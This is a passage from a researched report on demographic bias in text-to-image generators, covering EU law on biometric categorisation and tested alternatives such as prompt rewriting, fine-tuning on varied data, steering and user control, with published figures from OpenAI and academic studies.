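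The argument from discrimination supports using categories in audits much better than it supports using them in training. An audit of 3,200 images needs categories but not an automatic classifier. One person could label the images in about nine hours at ten seconds each, and several paid volunteers could do it in a week, with the option to disagree or to say that a face fits no category. Only training needs more labels than people can supply. Someone who accepts that discrimination must be measurable can still reject the training loop, or at least ask for a separate justification for building the classifier it depends on.

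### Google and Microsoft withdraw gender labels

Two large companies decided to stop offering some of these labels to the public. In February 2020 Google told developers that its Cloud Vision service would label people in pictures as "person" instead of "man" or "woman", because gender cannot be inferred from appearance. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its Azure Face service would stop inferring gender, age, emotion and several other attributes. It closed these features to new customers at once and gave existing customers a year to adapt. Microsoft kept the features for a few controlled purposes, such as an app that describes people to blind users.

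Google's reason applies the critics' premise to photographs of real people. Microsoft's exception is closer to the argument from perception, since a blind user may want to know what a sighted person would see. Both decisions ended an easy way to classify large numbers of faces, but neither affects the classifiers in these experiments, because FairFace, CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL run on a researcher's own computer, where no company can switch them off.

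### The European ban and its exceptions

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans "biometric categorisation systems that categorise individually natural persons based on their biometric data" if the aim is "to deduce or infer" their race, sexual orientation, sex life, political opinions, trade union membership, or religious or philosophical beliefs. The ban has applied since February 2025 and covers selling such a system as well as using it.

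Gender is not on the list, so this ban would not cover the Berlin ticket machines, although Keyes and the people Hamidi and colleagues interviewed were worried about that kind of system.

The ban also has an exception for "any labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images". This appears to allow researchers to label photographs by race so that they can balance a collection, as FairFace did. The scope of the exception is less certain, because Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28*, a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidelines, describes it as applying when categorisation is "strictly necessary" for labelling or filtering, which sounds narrower than the Act. The question of consent also returns, since a collection that breaks data protection law would not count as "lawfully acquired".

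Labelling generated faces during training probably falls outside the ban for a different reason. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists five conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. Two of them are that the system categorises individuals and that it does so from their biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as personal data about the physical or behavioural characteristics of a natural person (a real human being), so a generated face that depicts no real person meets neither condition. This is an inference from the definitions, and it would be much weaker for a picture of a named person or an edited photograph of a user.

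The same classifier can therefore be legal in one setting and illegal in another. A developer may use it to score generated images of ecologists, but a shop that used it to infer its customers' race would appear to meet all five conditions. The law is a stronger restraint than a research licence because it applies to people who never agreed to it and a public authority can enforce it. However, it covers only race and the other listed traits, and applies only where EU law does.

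### The 2026 rules on sensitive data

European law has also partly accepted the argument that discrimination can't be shown without categories. EU data protection law generally forbids organisations to process "special categories" of data, which include racial or ethnic origin. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, who needed the data to find and correct bias. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. They replaced that exception with a new Article 4a, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as extending the legal basis for detecting bias.

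The change was contested. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping such processing to what is strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards (reported in the National Law Review). After the negotiations, the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) argued, among other complaints in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), that the amendments weaken or complicate the protection of sensitive data.

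DLA Piper, another law firm, explains that Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process the data only as far as strictly necessary, and only if they cannot achieve the aim with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. A general image generator is not normally a high-risk system, so its developer would first have to establish that the article applies and on what terms.

A condition of this kind could matter a great deal for image generators, because they produce synthetic faces. A developer who only wants to audit a generator already has thousands of synthetic faces, and would struggle to explain why the audit needs racial data about real people. A developer building a classifier has a better case, since most of SpaFreq's training data was photographs, but would still have to show that generated faces alone would not be enough.

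## Alternatives that have been used or tested

A developer can change who appears in generated pictures without rewarding the generator for a classifier's scores. The options include rewriting the prompt, fine-tuning on more varied pictures, steering the generator during generation, and leaving the choice to the user. With most of these, the developer still needs a demographic classifier to check whether the method worked, but using a classifier for this is less risky than using it to supply the reward.

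### Prompt rewriting at OpenAI

In July 2022 OpenAI changed its image generator, DALL-E 2, to draw a wider range of people when a prompt didn't specify their race or gender. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) reports that DALL-E's pictures for occupation prompts showed a range of skin tones and both stereotypically masculine and stereotypically feminine features. Other stereotypes remained. For example, prompts that mentioned Africa still produced pictures that showed African countries mainly as poor.

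OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a system in which ChatGPT expands the user's request into a more detailed prompt and sends that to the image generator. In an early trial, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to describe more diverse people when a request was vague. A request for "a portrait of a veterinarian" might then become a prompt for a veterinarian of a particular race and gender.

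Adding race and gender to the prompt as words can work without a face classifier. ChatGPT does this, and OpenAI tested whether it added these terms to the right prompts and in what proportions. Such a test measures the race and gender written in the prompt, which may differ from what viewers see in the picture.

OpenAI tested several configurations and scored how well the rewritten prompts matched the behaviour it wanted. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. ChatGPT scored 60.8 with its original instructions and 64.0 with the tuned ones. Adding a second rewriting step, by a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, raised the score to 77.1. Citing the trade-off between performance, delay and user experience, OpenAI launched with the configuration that scored 64.0, which provided about a fifth of the improvement achieved in testing.

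Rewriting a prompt can also change what the user asked for. Early versions of DALL-E 3 sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to non-human things. A description of one person can also affect how another looks. In one of OpenAI's examples, a woman plays the violin beside a male guitarist. When the prompt called the guitarist Asian, the violinist looked Asian too, although the prompt didn't mention her race.

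### The figures OpenAI has published

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (March 2025) compares demographic figures for DALL-E 3 and its successor, 4o image generation, which is part of ChatGPT's main model. The table gives the results for prompts that asked for one person, such as "a doctor".

| Result | DALL-E 3 | 4o image generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Male | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
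| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race label in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |

OpenAI seems to have run DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT for this comparison, so the left-hand column probably includes the effect of prompt rewriting. If so, the output was still far from balanced even with rewriting. The output of 4o image generation showed many more Black people than DALL-E 3's, but fewer East Asian people.

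The last two rows can look better than they should, because one different picture out of 20 is enough for a prompt to count as varied. A generator that drew 95% men for every prompt would still count as varied in gender 64% of the time. The new model scored only 46%, so for more than half of the prompts, all 20 pictures showed the same gender.

All these figures come from automatic labels. OpenAI cites FairFace for race and the Monk scale for skin tone, but gives no error rates. The 5% of people labelled Latino, for instance, could be very different from the share that viewers would perceive as Latino.

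OpenAI also used prompts such as "The founding fathers" to test for the opposite mistake, the kind behind the Gemini episode. The people in the pictures matched the expected appearance 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL-E 3.

More recent disclosures contain less on this subject. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, and its September card for version 2.5 report how well the safeguards block sexual, violent and other prohibited pictures. Neither gives figures for race, gender or skin tone. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it planned to keep improving demographic balance, but these cards don't show whether it has.

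### Stereotypes added by the rewriter

Rewriting prompts can introduce new stereotypes. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examined the rewriting step in DALL-E 3, OpenAI's later GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Imagen 4. Users typically cannot turn this step off. Developers who connect their own software to these systems can read the rewritten prompts, but website users cannot.

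The team wrote 280 prompts about everyday subjects and submitted each one in English without naming a country. They then added a place to each prompt and translated it into a language spoken there, as in "a living room in Italy" in Italian. They did this for 31 combinations of place and language, for a total of 8,960 prompts.

They measured how much each rewritten prompt differed in meaning from the version with no country, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47. A prompt about Finland should differ from one that names no country, so a high figure isn't a fault in itself, but the ranking suggests that the rewriters treat an American setting as the normal one.

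The added words are stronger evidence of stereotyping. For Swiss and Nordic settings, at least one of the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77% to 96% of the rewritten prompts, whatever the subject. The rewriting added snow and birch trees to prompts about Finland, even when they concerned politics or advertising. It added pyramids and sphinxes to prompts about Egypt, and sombreros and mariachi to prompts about Mexico.

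Urman and colleagues also combine two figures into a "flattening" score. The first is the share of a country's added vocabulary that is distinctive, and the second is the share of prompts that contain the top ten distinctive words. They want a high score only when both figures are high, but they take a simple average, so one high figure can be enough to produce a high score. Shares of 20% and 90%, which are typical of the Swiss and Nordic results, give 0.55, the highest score they highlight. The word lists are easier to interpret than a ranking by this score.

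To test whether the image generators would have drawn these things anyway, the team gave two generators with no rewriting step both the original prompts about the United States, Britain, Australia and India and GPT-Image-1.5's rewritten versions. A vision-language model then described the pictures. Kangaroos and the outback were distinctive of the Australian pictures only after rewriting, as were cobblestones and pubs for Britain. India was a partial exception, because bindis and curry appeared even with the original prompts, and rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

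This is good evidence that GPT-Image-1.5's rewriter adds stereotypes that reach the picture. For the other two rewriters, the evidence is only a correlation between the rewritten prompts and the pictures. The image generators also contribute. On average, only 33% to 46% of the words that distinguished a country's pictures also distinguished its rewritten prompts.

The audit needed no demographic classifier because it measured culture rather than race or gender. The team points out that the same comparison would work for gender. A researcher could submit matching prompts about men and women and see which details the rewriter adds to each.

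### Rewriting with a list of stereotypes

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) presents a research version of prompt rewriting designed to handle culture more carefully. The software searches about 1,200 hand-checked statements for the five closest to the user's prompt, and GPT-4o uses those five to rewrite the prompt. Some of the statements record a stereotype, some contradict one, and some describe a cultural practice or style of dress.

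GPT-4o then scores the new prompt for bias, inclusiveness and cultural appropriateness. The process stops once the score reaches 0.75 and the new prompt is close enough in meaning to the original. After five unsuccessful attempts, the software uses the last version. GPT-4o scores only the text, and the researchers have not yet tested whether its scores predict the balance of the pictures.

The researchers use FairFace again at that stage, to label pictures for 100 prompts about occupations. In one comparison using Stable Diffusion, racial imbalance over the whole set of pictures fell by 0.140 on their scale, but the average imbalance within each prompt fell by only 0.037. The rewritten prompts may explain the difference. In one, GPT-4o added "male" and "middle-aged", so ten pictures from that prompt would all show middle-aged men, and the variety would have to come from other prompts.

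FairFace also detected 395 fewer faces after rewriting. If some groups' faces became harder to detect than others', the measured balance would change for that reason alone. Some results got worse on two of the eight generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers attribute this to safety filters and to conflicts between cultural details in the same prompt.

*Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) tested prompt rewriting on pictures from DALL-E, Midjourney and Stability AI. Rewriting the prompts reduced an index of stereotypes, scored by GPT-4o, by about 61%. But interviews with users suggested that the new pictures could be less relevant to the request and fit its context less well.

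### Varied training data

Developers can also fine-tune a generator on pictures of more varied people. Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023) tested this at the image and video generation company Runway in *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*. They combined 57 ethnicities and 170 professions with different ages, genders, clothes and places, and had GPT-3.5 turn the combinations into detailed prompts. They then used the generator Stable Diffusion XL to produce about 89,000 pictures from these prompts.

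The team fine-tuned SDXL and the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pictures. They used captions with words for ethnicity and gender in one version and removed those words in the other, so the caption for a picture of a Black woman working as a doctor might mention only a doctor. They tested each model on 340 neutral prompts, with ten pictures per prompt.

| Model | Light skin | Medium skin | Dark skin | Women |
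| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 81% | 2% | 18% | 31% |
| Captions with ethnicity and gender | 57% | 12% | 32% | 47% |
| Captions without them | 61% | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| SDXL, original | 91% | 1% | 8% | 32% |
| Captions with ethnicity and gender | 85% | 2% | 14% | 31% |
| Captions without them | 74% | 14% | 12% | 38% |

The training pictures had roughly equal numbers of men and women, but the share of women in the pictures generated after training ranged from 31% to 61%. Unlike training with a reward, this method doesn't respond to how balanced the output is, so a developer can only try a mix, measure the result and try again. Picture quality didn't seem to suffer. People compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 before and after training on captions without the demographic words, and preferred the new model's faces 64.1% of the time.

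A classifier's errors can still affect the outcome. The team used BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, to label gender and skin tone. On 750 pictures that the team labelled by hand, BLIP-2 was right about gender 99.9% of the time but about skin tone only 63.4%. The team also used it to select 35,600 training pictures balanced by skin tone. After training on this set, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 39% light, 26% medium and 34% dark skin. Those figures also come from BLIP-2's labels, so any consistent mistake would have affected both the choice of training pictures and the measurement of the result.

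The training pictures may also contain stereotypes. They reflect how SDXL depicts an accountant or a nurse of each ethnicity, and one of the two clothing options in the prompts was "wearing ethnic clothes". A model trained on such pictures could learn to draw a wider range of people but dress them in stereotypical ethnic clothing. Only 596 of the 89,000 prompts were for non-binary people.

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 card that it planned to add more diverse examples to a later stage of its generator's training. It did not say how many examples it would add or how it would choose them.

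### Skin tone instead of race

Some researchers measure skin tone, which avoids assigning anyone a race. The Monk scale, designed by the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten shades. The older Fitzpatrick scale has six types and comes from dermatology, where it is used to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. In practice, researchers merge these categories into fewer groups. Esposito and colleagues use three, and OpenAI uses four in its 2025 figures.

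Measuring skin tone can reveal a preference for lighter-skinned Black people that race labels alone would miss. In OpenAI's figures for images of one person, 19% of the people were Black, but only 12% had dark skin and none had very dark skin. If both sets of labels are accurate, at least 7 of every 19 Black people in the images had light or medium skin.

But skin tone leaves out most of what viewers use to place a person in a group, including facial features and hair. Many East Asian and White people have similar skin tones, as do many South Asian and Black people. A generator could therefore produce every shade in equal numbers and never draw an East Asian face. It could also darken the skin of people who otherwise look European.

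Lighting is another source of error. The brightness of skin in a photograph depends roughly on the amount of light multiplied by the fraction that the skin reflects, so skin that reflects 30% of the light looks as bright as skin that reflects 60% under half as much light. Shadows, camera settings and coloured light also affect the result. People can partly allow for this by looking at the rest of the scene, but a classifier may not. A generator trained on skin-tone scores could therefore learn to change the lighting instead of the skin tone. A developer could check for this by measuring whether backgrounds darken along with faces.

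Zhang and colleagues, whose batch-wide reward is described earlier, used skin tone instead of race but still needed a classifier. The classifier sorts faces into four groups from light to dark, and a batch of 16 pictures gets the highest reward when each group contains four. For training prompts, the team used captions of pictures from Pinterest, where most of them worked, and removed captions that mentioned race or ethnicity.

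On 100 occupations, training reduced the measure of imbalance, which is 0 for equal shares, only moderately, from 0.556 to 0.453. If one shade dominated and the other three were equally common, the dominant shade's share would have fallen from about 73% to 64% of the pictures. Picture quality also fell, with the average score from ImageReward, the model of human preferences, dropping from 0.273 to 0.093. Training on skin tone, preferences and the correct placement of objects together raised the preference score to 0.701 and improved skin tone balance almost as much as training on skin tone alone.

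### Rewards for general variety

It is also possible to reward variety without using identity labels during training. In Miao, Wang and colleagues' *Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, presented at a computer vision conference in 2024, the reward compares a few generated pictures with about 50 reference pictures. A neural network converts each picture into a list of numbers, and a formula measures how similar the lists are. One version of the reward is

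reward = 2 × (average similarity between generated and reference pictures) − (average similarity among the generated pictures) − (average similarity among the reference pictures).

The generator's reward rises when its pictures resemble the references and falls when they resemble each other. The last term stays constant during training. Each picture's credit is how much the reward would fall without it.

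Choosing the reference images still depends on labels. To balance gender, for example, the team took 25 pictures of men and 25 of women from CelebA, a labeled set of celebrity photographs. The references may also differ in unintended ways. If the people with glasses in the reference images tend to be older, a generator that learns to draw more people with glasses may also draw more older people.

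The method worked well on the single prompt "a headshot of a person". The original Stable Diffusion had a gender score equivalent to a split of about 89 to 11, and training brought this to about 52 to 48. CLIP supplied the gender labels for these scores, and its image encoder also converted the pictures into numbers for the training reward, so the result needs to be confirmed with an evaluator that was not used in training.

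Balancing several attributes together would be harder because each combination would have fewer references. For example, 50 references divided among five races and two genders would leave five for each combination. In tests on other kinds of picture, Miao and colleagues found that 30 references were enough but five gave worse results.

Without balanced references, a reward for variety may have little effect on who appears, because the network's lists of numbers describe the whole picture, including background, pose, clothing and light. If a new background changes a picture's list nine times as much as a change in the person's perceived race does, a generator could earn most of the reward by drawing White men in a forest, in a laboratory and on a boat. When Miao and colleagues trained a generator on ImageNet, a collection of pictures of objects and animals, the improvements included more varied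 backgrounds.

Onoda and colleagues also trained a generator for variety unrelated to demographics. They rewarded Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for covering seven colour and brightness categories, which software measured directly from the pixels. The average score of the best picture for each category rose from 0.236 to 0.370. The reward needed no learned classifier, but it did not encourage variety in the people depicted.

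They also class *DiverseGRPO*, a 2026 method by Liu, Huang and colleagues, as a reward for overall diversity, unlike their own rewards for chosen categories. Such a method suits users who want several different-looking pictures, but a developer who wants a particular mix of people would still need to measure that mix separately.

### Steering during generation

Steering methods intervene each time the generator makes a picture, without changing its weights. FairImagen, by Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt. Weak Guidance, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), steers the process that turns random noise into a picture. Onoda and colleagues compared both with their own training method on the same 200 occupation prompts. In the table, text alignment is how well a picture fits its prompt, as measured by CLIP, and higher numbers are better in every column.

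| Method | Fairness Score by FairFace | Fairness Score by Qwen2.5-VL | Text alignment | PickScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.494 | 0.286 | 0.222 | 0.784 |
| FairImagen | 0.516 | 0.320 | 0.152 | 0.731 |
| Weak Guidance | 0.738 | 0.612 | 0.156 | 0.733 |
| Coverage training | 0.771 | 0.644 | 0.225 | 0.793 |

Weak Guidance came close to coverage training on racial balance and did much better than training with counts. But it reduced text alignment by about 30%, so the pictures probably showed the requested occupation less clearly. FairImagen lost slightly more text alignment and improved balance less than a tenth as much.

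The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the steering methods. Onoda and colleagues tried several settings for each method and reported the one with the highest Fairness Score. A weaker setting might have kept more of the prompt's meaning while still improving the balance. Comparing the methods at the same level of text alignment would be more informative.

Steering has a practical advantage over fine-tuning because a developer can switch it off for particular prompts, such as those about Vikings or popes. However, steering needs extra computation for every picture, whereas fine-tuning needs it only during training. The steering methods don't need a classifier's reward, but the evidence that they work still comes from classifications by FairFace, CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL.

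### Human rating

People can judge a generator's balance directly. In one test, Zhang and colleagues showed raters two sets of six pictures for the same prompt and asked which set had more diverse skin tones. The raters didn't have to assign a race, or even a specific shade, to anyone. Such a comparison also measures what users would notice when looking at several pictures side by side.

The answers show only which of the two sets is more varied, and both could be far from balanced. The instructions included examples showing that a good set has a balance of light and dark skin, so the answers reflect that standard as well as the raters' own impressions.

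People can't rate images fast enough to keep up with training, so a developer could collect a limited number of ratings and train a model to predict them. The generator would then be trained against an automatic scoring model again, but this one would rate the variety of a set of images instead of labelling each face. The generator might still learn to exploit it.

General ratings of picture quality are not a substitute. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a generator only on ImageReward, the imbalance in skin tone rose from 0.567 to 0.659. If the other three shades were equally common, the dominant shade's share would have risen from about 74% to 82%. ImageReward was trained on people's judgments of individual pictures, and a preference that hardly matters in one picture can change the overall mix when training applies it thousands of times.

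### User control

The simplest alternative is to let users say who they want to see. A request for "a Black woman working as an ecologist" requires no target distribution or demographic classifier. In its 2025 card, OpenAI points to this option and to ChatGPT's personalisation settings, and says that its figures do not imply a single correct balance of race or gender.

Describing a person's identity in the prompt gives users control only if the generator follows the prompt. Esposito and colleagues cite earlier research in which most generators produced stereotyped images even when the prompt specified the person's identity. Developers can have viewers or a classifier check whether the image matches the prompt.

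User control also leaves the default unchanged for everyone who doesn't specify race or gender. If most people type "an ecologist" and accept the result, the pictures that reach the public will have the same skew as before. Users from groups that the generator seldom draws would have to add words to the prompt every time they wanted someone who looked like them.

In the long term, OpenAI aims to adapt the default to the user's location. This might give users in Nairobi and Oslo more familiar results, but the company would have to choose a target for each place. It could also make pictures less varied for people in places with little diversity.

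A product could combine prompt rewriting with user control by showing the expanded prompt before it makes the picture. If ChatGPT had added "a South Asian man", the user would see that the software had made that choice and could keep, change or remove the words. The user could also remove other unwanted details, such as a sombrero or a chalet.

The table compares the alternatives. "Tested" means that researchers have tried the method, not that any commercial product is known to use it.

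| Alternative | Status | Need for demographic labels | Cost | Visible to users? | Main failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt rewriting | Deployed | Words in the prompt, plus a classifier or people to check the pictures | A short extra step for each request | Usually not on websites | Changes requests and can add stereotypes |
| Varied training data | Tested, and planned by OpenAI | Needed to create or choose the pictures and to check the result | Tens of thousands of pictures and a training run | No | Final shares are hard to control |
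| Skin-tone reward | Tested | Skin-tone labels throughout training | A large training run | No | Ignores other features and may respond to lighting |
| Reference-picture reward | Tested | Needed to choose balanced references and to check the result | A training run and a small set of pictures | No | May vary the background instead of the people |
| Steering during generation | Tested | Needed to check the result | Extra computation for every picture | Only if the product offers a setting | Pictures fit the prompt less well |
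| Human rating | Used in research | Judgements by people, who can compare whole sets | Paid time for every round | No | Too slow to guide each training step |
| User control | Deployed | None, unless someone checks the pictures | Very little | Yes | Leaves the default skew in place |
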